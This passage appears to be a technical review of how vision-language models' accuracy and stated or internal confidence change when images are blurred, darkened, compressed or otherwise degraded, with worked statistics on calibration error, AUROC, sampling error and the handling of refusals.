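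An RCE above 100% means that the model does worse with the altered image than with no image. This happened to Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, where elastic distortion lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than the visual gain of 7.1 points. Saxena and colleagues call such effects truly adversarial, but the 0.3-point difference is one or two questions out of 532.

The no-image accuracy is also the level to which confidence should fall when the picture becomes unreadable. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, that level is about 41%, above the 25% expected from random guessing, because the wording of the questions and options gives some answers away. A confidence score that dropped to 25% would therefore be too low.

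### Choosing the loss first

A tester can also work backwards by picking the loss and then searching for the strength that produces it. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, did this in a study of how VLMs use image information that enters at several layers. They needed comparable damage across very different tasks, so they desaturated the images for questions about color, blurred them for questions about stripes, and lowered the resolution for reading text. They set the strengths by what can be called retained ability:

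$$\text{retained ability} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{degraded}} - \text{chance}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{chance}}$$

A value of 1 means the effect doesn't reduce accuracy, and 0 means the model is guessing. The targets were 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A model with 88% clean accuracy on four-option questions is 63 points above chance (25%), so its target accuracies are about 72%, 57% and 41%.

A measure of lost accuracy that doesn't subtract chance can overstate how much ability a model has left. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific image questions, uses 1 minus the ratio of altered to clean accuracy, without subtracting chance. By this measure, a model that drops from 88% to 25% on four-option questions has lost 72% of its accuracy, which suggests that it keeps over a quarter of its ability when it is doing no better than guessing.

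Chance accuracy can also be too low a floor. If every MMBench question had four options, a retained ability of 0.25 would put InternVL3.5-4B at 40%, slightly below the 41% it scores with no image, so even hiding the picture completely would not lower its accuracy that far. Replacing chance with the no-image accuracy in the formula fixes this, and retained ability then equals 1 minus the RCE (as a fraction). The three levels for this model become 75%, 64% and 53%.

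Du and colleagues used the same strengths for all their models and chose them to meet the targets in the median model, so an individual model may be far from the targets. At the strongest blur, the median model was meant to keep a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, but Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B each lost 50 points of accuracy on the direction of stripes. If there were two directions to choose from, both models lost all their above-chance accuracy.

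Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, studied how deep inside a VLM the damage from a bad image can still be repaired. They wanted blur, noise and low light to do about equal harm, so they chose a severity for each combination of model, question set and effect. For each combination, they tested severities 5 to 8, out of eight, on 200 questions and kept the lowest one that lowered accuracy by at least 15 points. If none did, they kept the strongest and marked it as falling short.

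They then measured the loss again on the full evaluation set, after dropping question types on which the model could not beat chance even with clean images. A condition counted as matched if

$$\Delta + 1.645\,\text{SE}(\Delta) \ge 0.15$$

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in Δ. Of 57 conditions, 47 passed: all 21 on MMBench, 17 of 21 on GQA, a set of two-option questions about photographs, and 9 of 15 on CV-Bench, which covers counting, position and distance.

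The rule is lenient. A measured loss of 12 points with a standard error of 2 passes, because 12 + 3.3 is more than 15. With fewer questions, the standard error grows and smaller losses pass. The rule also has no upper limit, although Bhutani and colleagues flag losses above 30 points, which happened once. "Matched" therefore means that the data do not rule out a loss of 15 points or more.

A fixed loss suits the graded test because it is in the same units as the fall in confidence. But the same loss can leave models with very different amounts of ability. With four options, a 15-point loss leaves a retained ability of 0.76 when clean accuracy is 88%, but only 0.57 when it is 60%. Retained ability is therefore better for setting comparable levels across question sets, and a tester who knows the clean accuracy can convert it to points.

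Setting the strength separately for each model also means that the models are tested on different images. That is reasonable for comparing confidence scores at equal accuracy loss, but it can't show which model loses less accuracy in the same fog.

Neither study tested confidence scores. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) does test uncertainty scores on altered images, but it set the strength of its visual alterations by judgment, aiming for damage that was visible but left the content recognizable. Mild glass blur would meet that standard, and so would effects that don't reduce accuracy at all.

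*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows why it is worth including a level that has little effect on accuracy. Under some of the paper's four image conditions, Gemma4-E4B's accuracy changed only moderately, but the AUROC of one uncertainty score dropped much more. For another model, accuracy rose slightly and ECE improved while AUROC fell. A test limited to alterations with a large effect on accuracy would miss such changes.

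### How well the loss is known

As with image classifiers, the accuracy one model loses is a poor predictor of how much another will lose. In Ferdous's severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to chance, while that of SmolVLM, the other model in the study, fell from 97% to 42%. In *VLM-RobustBench*, strong shot noise lowered accuracy on MMBench by 12.9 points for Gemma and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

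The accuracy lost depends as much on the questions. Inverting the colors lowered the nine models' accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench but by 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Nearly identical effects can also lower accuracy by very different amounts in two studies. Accuracy fell 1.6 points when Saxena and colleagues dimmed pictures to 10% of their brightness, while Qwen2-VL-2B's fell 77 points when Ferdous dimmed them to 15%. The two studies used different models and questions, and Ferdous's low-light effect also adds noise, which destroys detail that dimming alone would preserve.

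The loss can also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. On MMMU-Pro, strong upsampling lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.9 points when it answered directly and by 23.1 points in the version that reasons first. The reasoning version also had more accuracy to lose, since it scored 50% on clean images, compared with 35% for direct answers. Anyone running a graded test therefore has to measure the accuracy loss with the same model, questions and prompt that the test will use.

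Even then, the measurement has a margin of error. When an effect is applied, some answers go from right to wrong and some go from wrong to right. If *f*₊ is the share of questions that flip from right to wrong and *f*₋ the share that flip from wrong to right, then for *n* questions

$$\Delta = f_+ - f_- \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{f_+ + f_- - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Saxena and colleagues report the rates of both kinds of flip, averaged over effects and models. The last column below shows the standard error that the formula gives for a single model with those average rates.

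| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss, points | 95% interval, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low severity | 1.79% | 1.05% | 0.7 | −0.4 to 1.9 |
| MMBench, high severity | 6.33% | 1.78% | 4.6 | 2.7 to 6.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, low severity | 2.16% | 1.74% | 0.4 | −1.3 to 2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, high severity | 4.47% | 2.82% | 1.7 | −0.6 to 3.9 |

Several hundred questions are too few to distinguish a typical low-severity loss from zero, and on MMMU-Pro they are too few to distinguish even a typical high-severity loss from zero. Averaging over nine models narrows the interval around the estimated loss, but by less than nine independent samples would, because all the models answer the same questions and probably find the same ones hard.

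The intervals would be even wider if the tester treated the clean and altered answers as two unrelated samples of 869. The first would run from roughly −2.4 to 3.8. Asking the same questions about both versions of the images removes most of the noise, but only if the tester keeps the individual answers and counts how many changed.

This affects the finding that losses often shrink as severity rises. Saxena and colleagues fixed all the random seeds and conclude that the reversals reflect the models' true behavior, not sampling variance. Fixed seeds make a rerun give the same result, but a different set of 532 questions could still put the severity levels in a different order. When two levels lose nearly the same accuracy, a single question is enough to create a reversal. Many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro may have arisen this way. The reversal for glass blur on MMBench is much less likely to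 depend on the choice of questions, because all four model families lost more accuracy at low severity than at high.

### Bias from choosing by result

Picking levels by their measured loss adds another error. Suppose a blur actually lowers accuracy by 14 points, and a tester who wants a 15-point level measures the loss on 200 questions, with a standard error of 3 points. The tester accepts the blur if the measured loss is at least 15 points, which happens about 37% of the time. In those cases the measured loss averages about 17 points, because the tester accepts the blur only when the sample overstates the loss.

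If the tester then measures confidence on the same 200 questions, a score that correctly fell 14 points will seem to have fallen 3 points too little. On new questions, the measured accuracy loss would average 14 points and the score would pass. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing alteration strengths on a calibration set and running the experiments on other items.

Choosing questions by how the models answered them causes a related bias. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* measures the effect of a moderate blur on 100 questions that both of its models had answered correctly on clean images. Clean accuracy on such a set is always 100%, so answers can change only from right to wrong. At low severity in *VLM-RobustBench*, counting only those changes would give a loss of 1.8 points on MMBench, when the net loss was actually 0.7. A confidence score that fell by the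 right amount would then seem to have fallen too little.

### When an uncertainty score does not move

The model in *BEiTScore++* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) rates how well a caption fits an image, from 0 to 1, and gives an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. The width of the interval is the uncertainty score, so it should grow as the model's ratings become less accurate. On unaltered images from five collections, the correlation between width and error was between 0.25 and 0.57 for the larger version of the model.

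They then blurred the images in 3,624 image–caption pairs. Before doing so, they removed many pairs that people had rated zero, because blur might make the model more certain of a low rating that was already correct. At blur level 10, the median interval width rose from about 0.40 to 0.45. At level 20, the intervals narrowed again, while the average rating kept falling.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that the intervals narrow because the model becomes confident that a badly blurred image doesn't match its caption. If so, it would give a low rating with a narrow interval to a caption that people rated highly. The uncertainty score would then fail where it matters most, because the model would be most confident in some of its largest errors. A test that stopped at level 10 would have missed the narrowing.

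Changing the contrast did not change the widths. Gomes and colleagues interpret this as robustness to photometric changes, meaning changes in light and color that leave shapes alone, but the widths alone can't show whether they are right. If the ratings stayed as accurate as before, their interpretation is correct, and unchanged widths are the right result in a graded test. If the contrast changes made the ratings less accurate, the uncertainty score failed to reflect the loss.

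The same gap affects the results that look better. Under noise, JPEG compression, blocked-out patches and warping, the average interval width grew by 0.01 to 0.03. Gomes and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to structural damage. But in *VLM-RobustBench*, heavy JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. If JPEG compression does as little harm to caption ratings, the wider intervals it produces are a small false alarm.

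Measuring how much each alteration reduces accuracy would settle these questions. The measurements would be the average distance between the model's rating and the human one, and the share of human ratings that fall inside the intervals. They would need no new labels, because people have already rated the original pairs.

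## Asking models how sure they are

In 2025, Borszukovszki and colleagues tested the stated confidence of three commercial models, GPT-4 Vision (2023), Gemini Pro Vision (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024). They altered images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, at five severities each. They left out motion and zoom blur because these can change what a picture seems to show.

The questions came in three sets. The easy set had 36 questions chosen at random from a standard collection, such as what color a plane is. The hard set had 29 deliberately tricky questions about scenes in Japan, such as where a photograph was taken. The last set had 13 counting questions, some nearly impossible. Asking three models each question with 16 versions of its image took 3,744 queries.

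On the first two sets, the model had to rate its confidence, but the prompt included no explanation that a rating of 70% should mean being right 70% of the time. On the counting questions, the model had to give an estimate and a range that it was 95% confident contained the true number.

### Accuracy, confidence and ECE by severity

On the easy set, accuracy fell slightly as severity rose, while mean confidence stayed fairly level. Confidence exceeded accuracy for every model and effect at every severity. ECE rose with severity in all nine combinations of model and effect, but only a little for blur and JPEG compression. The worst combination was Claude under Gaussian noise. On the hard set, accuracy was lower and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly, including under blur and JPEG compression. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on both sets.

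Borszukovszki and colleagues plot these values without listing them, but they list the *R*² of a straight-line fit of ECE against severity for each combination.

| | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set, noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Easy set, blur | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Easy set, JPEG | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Hard set, noise | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Hard set, blur | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
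| Hard set, JPEG | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

*R*² measures how steady the rise is, so an ECE that rose steadily from 0.10 to only 0.11 would have an *R*² of 1. If each line is fitted to six values (the original images and five severities), unrelated points would give an *R*² of about 0.2 on average and exceed 0.66 one time in twenty. All nine values on the hard set are above 0.66, but only two on the easy set are, so the evidence that calibration worsens comes mostly from the hard set's 29 questions.

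With only 36 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 2.8 points, and an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. The small sample also adds error to ECE. A model that gave all 36 answers at 0.8 confidence and had a true accuracy of 80% would still show an ECE of about 0.05 on average, because the share of right answers in a small sample is rarely exactly 80%. The steady rise on the hard set is more convincing than any single ECE value.

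Confidence did sometimes respond to blur in individual answers. Claude placed a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence from the original photograph, and still answered Kyoto as the blur increased, with confidence falling to 80%, 75% and then 70%. At the fourth severity it wrongly answered Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%.

The models did worse on the counting questions. Their 95% ranges contained the true number less than 25% of the time in most conditions, including on the original images. The estimates were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. Because coverage was already so low, adding noise or blur could not reduce it much further, so this part of the study shows overconfidence but not how it changes with image quality.

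### What refusals do to the averages

Because refusals counted toward neither accuracy nor confidence, a model could look better calibrated by refusing some questions, without changing how confident it was in the answers it gave.

Suppose a model would get 18 of 36 questions about badly blurred images right if it answered them all, at a confidence of 0.9. Now suppose it declines 12 of them, 10 of which it would have got wrong.

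| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers all 36 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| It declines 12, and the tester leaves them out | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| It declines 12, and the tester counts them as wrong with zero confidence | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The last row gives the model credit for declining, but it has its own flaw: a model that declined everything would have perfect calibration.

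Refusals also distort the measured drop in accuracy. In this example, the clean baseline covers 36 questions but the blurred condition covers only 24, and the 12 missing questions may have been harder even without the blur. Computing clean accuracy on the same 24 questions removes that problem.

GPT-4 Vision declined to answer far more often than the other two models under defocus blur on the easy set, and even more often on the hard set. It also had the lowest ECE on both, so part of its lead may come from the questions it skipped. Refusals can't explain all of it, since the models' ECE also differed under noise on the easy set, where all three declined at similar rates. Some refusals were unrelated to doubt, such as when Gemini blocked eight images as violating its safety settings, though none of the originals was explicit.

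Leaving refusals out of the average can also hide the fall in confidence that the test is meant to detect. GPT-4 Vision was asked what was on a sheep with a tag in its ear. It answered correctly with 95% confidence on the original image and 100% under the mildest noise. It then gave three wrong answers, at 95%, 100% and 90%. Under the heaviest noise, it wrote that it couldn't make out the details and put its confidence at 30%. Borszukovszki and colleagues treat that reply as a refusal, so their rule excludes its 30% from the average.

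Including such numbers isn't straightforward either, because it may be unclear what they refer to. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) showed printed five-character codes of various sizes to seven models and asked each model for the code, whether it was readable, and a confidence from 0 to 100. When the text was far too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol met the study's definition of a confident answer 98% of the time. In all those replies, the model reported that the code was unreadable, and the high number was its confidence in that judgment. A tester who averaged the numbers without reading the replies would have wrongly recorded extreme overconfidence.

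### Newer commercial models

The three models in the 2025 study are now several generations old. No study seems to have directly repeated it on current commercial models with the same effects and stated confidence, though later studies cover parts of it.

The next generation of models also gave high ratings that barely varied. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, three models looked for fractures in unaltered X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1).

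Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, ran a graded test on 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with medical images at two levels of damage that radiologists had set. They report that overconfidence grew with the damage. Their confidence score, however, comes from asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers vary:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

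Here *K* is the number of options and *p_i* is the share of the ten answers that chose option *i*. *C* measures how consistent the answers are, not how likely they are to be right. A model that chose the right option seven times in ten and each of three wrong ones once would have an accuracy of 0.70 but a *C* of 0.32, which would count as severe underconfidence. A model that always repeated the same wrong answer would have a *C* of 1. The change in *C* from one level of damage to the next is therefore more informative than the size of the gap between *C* and accuracy. But accuracy on the damaged images was on average only 3.0 points below clean accuracy, so there was little drop for *C* to reflect.

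The closest test of stated confidence in current models is the other half of Vohra and Xu's study. Online services shrink large photographs before the model receives them, which can erase a small object. The researchers asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, and added an option to say that the image didn't show enough detail. They then asked again with the photograph cut into tiles, which preserves more detail. The table covers the questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photograph. An answer counts as confident if the model stated a confidence of 70 or more.

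| | Chose "not enough detail" | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

All four models chose the extra option about half the time. When they picked an ordinary answer instead, the Claude models usually reported low confidence in it, and the Gemini models never did.

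Claude's confidence wasn't low for every photograph, which would have made its result mean little. Using tiles only after an unsure reply took 62% to 70% of the image data used when tiling every photograph, and accuracy was within 1.4 points. A score that was always low would have triggered tiling every time and saved no data. The study still isn't a graded test, because it has no ordered levels. It also selects questions that the model got wrong, so it can't show whether mean confidence fell as far as accuracy.

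### Forecasting accuracy before answering

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to forecast their accuracy before answering any of the test questions. They showed each model three example questions of one kind, with images at one level of damage, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. They repeated this with three sets of examples and three wordings and averaged the nine forecasts.

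The models had to read text, find small objects in large photographs, recognize attributes such as color, and read values from charts. The researchers applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and occlusion (gray rectangles over part of the picture), each at five levels. They chose the levels in a pilot with three models so that accuracy would fall in roughly even steps toward chance. They also lowered the resolution in steps and, in a separate test, raised the number of objects to count.

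They compared the predicted drop with the actual one. If *a_s* is a model's accuracy at level *s*, *â_s* is its forecast, and level 0 is the starting point, then

$$\text{drop error} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl|(\hat a_0 - \hat a_s) - (a_0 - a_s)\bigr|$$

For comparison, they replaced the forecast with the average actual drop of the other open-weight models and computed the same error. The table counts open-weight models.

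| | Models | Forecast a fall of 10 points or more | Forecast stayed within 5 points | Forecast too large a drop | Forecast less accurate than other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Occlusion | 25 | 23 | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| More objects | 27 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 23 |

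Under blur and occlusion, nearly all the models predicted that accuracy would fall, and most predicted too large a drop. Their forecasts often reached zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls only to the level of guessing. Forecasts that start too high add to the error. On undamaged images, across 11 kinds of task, the open-weight models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but reached 72%. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions drops from 72% to 25%, the level of guessing, while its forecast drops from 84% to zero. The predicted drop is 37 points too large, 25 because the forecast fell below the level of guessing and 12 because it started too high.

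The other models' average is a demanding comparison because it draws on thousands of marked answers to the same damaged images, while a forecast draws on three examples. The average predicts well, even though one model's accuracy loss is a poor guide to another's, because averaging many models evens out their differences and the strongest damage brings most models down to about the same level. It does worse for models that start with much higher accuracy. At lower resolutions, it missed the median open-weight model's drop by 6.4 points, but it missed GPT-6.1 Terra's by 13.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 12.1, and those two models' own forecasts were slightly closer. Under the other four kinds of damage, their forecasts were 2 and 3 points less accurate than the average, compared with 15 points for the open-weight models.

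Poor forecasts matter when a system uses them to choose an image size. Kim and Moon used each model's forecasts to pick the smallest image that would keep the accuracy loss within a set limit. Choices based on the open-weight models' forecasts were an average of 1.6 levels from the best choice, compared with 0.8 for choices based on other models' accuracy drops. Training three models on their own past drops reduced their average error from 1.7 levels to 1.0. Training them on a dissimilar model's drops reduced it to 1.2, so most of the gain came from learning how damage affects models in general.

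### Why confidence barely moved and forecasts moved too far

Confidence in single answers hardly changed in the 2025 study, while forecasts for whole sets of damaged images in Kim and Moon's study mostly fell too far. The strength of the damage probably explains part of this difference. Accuracy fell only slightly on the 2025 study's easy set, so confidence should have stayed nearly level. Kim and Moon damaged images much more heavily, including with an occlusion that hid 95% of the picture. JPEG compression lowered accuracy only a little in their study, and about a third of the forecasts for it stayed level.

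Refusals widen the difference because the 2025 averages leave out the images that a model declined to answer about, while a forecast covers all 100 questions. The omitted images are likely to be the ones the model was least sure of.

The prompts also differ. A model gives its rating after writing an answer, and Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback rewards confident-sounding language, which could carry over to the rating. The forecast prompt shows three damaged images before the model has given any answer. But this kind of prompt doesn't always produce low forecasts. When there were more objects to count, the forecasts hardly changed, and every model underestimated how much its accuracy would drop. The forecasts seem to respond more to visible damage than to difficulty.

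Newer models may be better at this, but the evidence is mixed. In 2026, Claude's stated confidence indicated when detail had been lost, but Gemini's did not. Ferdous found that the stated confidence of an older model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Kim and Moon also listed that model but excluded it from the blur, noise, JPEG and occlusion tests because too few of its forecasts followed the required format.

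To separate these explanations, a study would need to ask the same models both questions about the same damaged images and record every refusal. If the ratings stayed high while the forecasts fell to zero, the cause would be the prompt. If both fell, the flat ratings from 2025 would have more to do with the older models or the milder damage.

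## Stated and internal confidence compared

A tester who can download a model can compare its stated and internal confidence on the same answers. Ferdous did this in two studies in July 2026. The first tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The second, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested three versions of Qwen2-VL that differ in size and in how precisely their weights are stored.

Both studies use 100 food photographs, each with four answer options, in 19 conditions, which gave 3,800 answers in the first study. The table shows how many photographs each model got right. The settings are those Ferdous lists in the second study.

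| Effect | Settings, mild to severe | Qwen2-VL-2B | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 97 |
| JPEG compression | quality 30, 15, 7 | 99, 99, 95 | 97, 95, 89 |
| Motion blur | kernel setting 2, 4, 7 | 100, 98, 93 | 97, 96, 94 |
| Low light | brightness 50%, 30%, 15%, plus noise | 99, 92, 22 | 98, 92, 42 |
| Glare | brightness × 1.6, 2.2, 3.0 | 98, 93, 87 | 94, 87, 74 |
| Rotation | 5°, 12°, 20° | 100, 98, 99 | 96, 97, 96 |
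| Resampling | shrunk to 50%, 30%, 15%, then enlarged | 99, 95, 92 | 96, 97, 92 |

Qwen got at least 92 photographs right on 16 of the 18 altered sets, so those sets barely test its confidence. A model that always stated 88% confidence would have been within 12 points of Qwen's accuracy in every condition except severe low light.

Qwen's stated confidence barely changed, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 on both clean and damaged photographs. Its expected calibration error (ECE) even improved under some of the damage, falling from 0.090 on clean photographs to 0.036 under severe resampling, because accuracy had dropped to 92%, closer to the stated confidence.

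The prompt may have encouraged this habit because it included an example reply with a confidence of 85. Both studies used the same example. Repeating the test with 40 or 60 in the example would show whether the model was copying that number.

### Severe low light

In severe low light, accuracy fell a long way and confidence should have followed.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
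|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clean | 0.99 | 0.90 (stated) | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, severe glare | 0.87 | 0.87–0.90 (stated) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, severe low light | 0.22 | 0.87 (stated) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SmolVLM, clean | 0.97 | 0.935 (internal) | – | 0.77 |
| SmolVLM, severe JPEG | 0.89 | 0.901 (internal) | – | 0.75 |
| SmolVLM, severe glare | 0.74 | 0.905 (internal) | – | 0.67 |
| SmolVLM, severe low light | 0.42 | 0.838 (internal) | – | 0.54 |

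SmolVLM has no stated scores because it almost never wrote one. In pilot runs with three prompts, only one reply in fifteen contained a confidence number. The first study therefore compares stated with internal confidence in just one model.

Qwen's accuracy fell by 77 points and its stated confidence by about 3. Ferdous reports that its internal confidence barely changed either. SmolVLM's internal confidence fell by 10 points while its accuracy fell by 55. Its internal confidence also tracked smaller losses poorly. Severe glare and severe JPEG compression each lowered it by about 3 points, but glare lowered accuracy by 23 points and compression by only 8. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), Fauzan and Surya report that in dense fog, four of five small models still had a mean internal confidence of at least 0.68 when their accuracy was at chance.

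In most other conditions, Qwen's internal confidence was much better than its stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Ferdous's summary gives internal AUROC as 0.92 to 0.99, but the full results include lower values of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91 under glare. In severe low light, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, though the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.54 to 0.80 for stated, 0.48 to 0.75 for internal).

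An AUROC near 0.5 is not a flaw when a model is guessing. If Qwen couldn't recognize any of the darkened dishes, its 22 right answers were lucky guesses, which no confidence score could distinguish from the wrong ones. The ideal score would then have been 0.25 for every answer, which also gives an AUROC of 0.5. Qwen's failure was overconfidence, with a mean confidence of 0.87.

SmolVLM did better than guessing, so its score had something to find. Suppose it recognized 23 dishes and guessed the other 77, getting 19 of those right. A score that placed the recognized dishes above the guesses would have an AUROC of

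$$\frac{23 \times 1 + 19 \times 0.5}{42} \approx 0.77$$

SmolVLM's was 0.54, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.66.

The intervals for the easy conditions are misleading. Qwen got 99 of 100 photographs right under both mild JPEG compression and mild low light. Its stated AUROC was 1.00 under compression, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00, and 0.39 in low light, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.43. Ferdous computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the 100 answers. With only one wrong answer in each condition, the new samples can't show what scores other errors would get.

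Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen's stated confidence with temperature scaling, choosing *T* on clean photographs. A confidence of 0.90 is too low for 99% accuracy, so the best *T* was 0.5, which raises 0.90 to about 0.99. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but rose from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe low light, because the correction raised confidence there too.

### Model size and 4-bit storage

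The second study is about which model to run on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Qwen2-VL-2B has about two billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Qwen2-VL-7B has about seven billion. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to roughly a quarter. Ferdous tested the 2B model at both precisions and the 7B model at 4 bits. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions, except in the last row.

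| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, severe low light | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

From the 2B to the 7B model at 4 bits, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, while the AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.98. In the three low-light conditions, the 7B model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56.

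Ferdous concludes that the gap between the two scores widens with size, from 0.19 to 0.29. But the gap for the 2B model at 16 bits was 0.39, so measured from there it narrowed. Much of the apparent gain from size may also come from 4-bit storage having damaged the smaller model but not the larger one. Testing the 7B model at 16 bits would help separate the effects of size and storage.

ECE gave the opposite ranking of the two scores. For the 2B model at 16 bits, ECE was 0.011 for stated confidence and 0.053 for internal confidence. Stated confidence stayed near 0.9, which matched the overall accuracy of 90%. If it was still near 0.9 in severe low light, where accuracy was 60%, it was about 30 points too high. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar case, in which DriveFusionQA-4B had fairly low ECE and Brier scores but an AUROC close to chance.

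To test the internal scores in use, Ferdous set a threshold at which each 4-bit model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then applied the same threshold to the altered ones. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39 of the 100 photographs and got them all right. Without a threshold it would have got 80 right, so the threshold blocked 20 wrong answers and 41 right ones. The 2B model answered 48 and got about 6 wrong. Under severe glare it answered 65 and got 12 wrong.

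The 7B model's internal confidence clearly responded to the darkness, unlike the scores in the first study. But 39 right answers in a row are too few to show that the threshold is safe, since a true error rate of 7% would produce such a run about one time in 17.

### Two results for the same darkness

Both studies cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B got 22% right in the first study and about 60% in the second, whether stored at 16 bits or 4. The 95% interval for an accuracy *a* measured on 100 photographs is roughly

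$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{100}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the margin of sampling error is about 10 points either way, so the interval runs from 50% to 70%. The upper end of the interval for the first study's result is 30%, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

Ferdous does not explain the 38-point difference. One documented change is that the first study took the answer from a line starting with "Answer:", while the second also accepted replies that contained only a dish's name. If the first study marked such replies wrong, its accuracy would be too low. But in the second study the 16-bit model gave a confidence number in 99% of its 1,900 replies, so at most about 19 could have contained only a name. Even if all 19 were correct and came from severe low light, they would account for only half of the difference.

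More lenient scoring should also have raised accuracy in the conditions other than severe low light, but average accuracy there works out to 96% in the first study and 92% in the second. Something specific to the dark images therefore probably changed, possibly the amount of noise, which the list of settings doesn't give. Different photographs or wrong options could also matter, if some dishes are easier to tell apart in the dark. Ferdous released the code and individual answers for both studies, so someone could check.

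Until then, the 77-point loss is not a reliable estimate of this effect, even for the same model. A tester who relied on it in the second study would have expected far too large a fall in confidence.

The small sample also limits comparisons between models. The 7B model's 21-point lead over the 4-bit 2B model in severe low light has a 95% interval of about 9 to 33 points if the two models' answers are treated as separate samples. Comparing the models photograph by photograph would probably narrow this interval.

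### Replies without a confidence number

At 4 bits, the 2B model often replied with just a dish's name, without a confidence number. Its stated AUROC therefore covers only about 1,200 answers, while its internal AUROC can be computed from all 1,900. Stated AUROC was higher at 4 bits (0.61) than at 16 (0.56), but that doesn't show that rounding the parameters improved stated confidence, because the replies without a number may differ from the rest.

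In a hypothetical example, a model gets 70 of 100 blurred photographs right and gives a confidence number in 64 of its replies. Those numbers average 0.88.

| The 36 replies without a number | Accuracy of the other 64 | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 right, 7 wrong | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 25 right, 11 wrong | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 16 right, 20 wrong | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Missing numbers can bias stated confidence up or down, depending on why they are missing. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), 4% to 11% of replies had no number, usually because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident" instead. The study dropped these replies from its analysis of stated confidence but kept them for its other measures. If the replies expressed doubt, dropping them makes stated confidence look higher than it was.

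The format of a reply can distort internal confidence too. When a model replies with only a dish's name, the probability of the first token reflects both the choice of dish and the choice to skip the word "Answer". If the model would name the same dish in either format but could use either one, that token might have a probability of only 0.6. A right answer in this format could then score below a wrong answer in the requested format, which would lower AUROC. This may explain some of the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 at 4 bits. Computing AUROC separately for each format would show how much.

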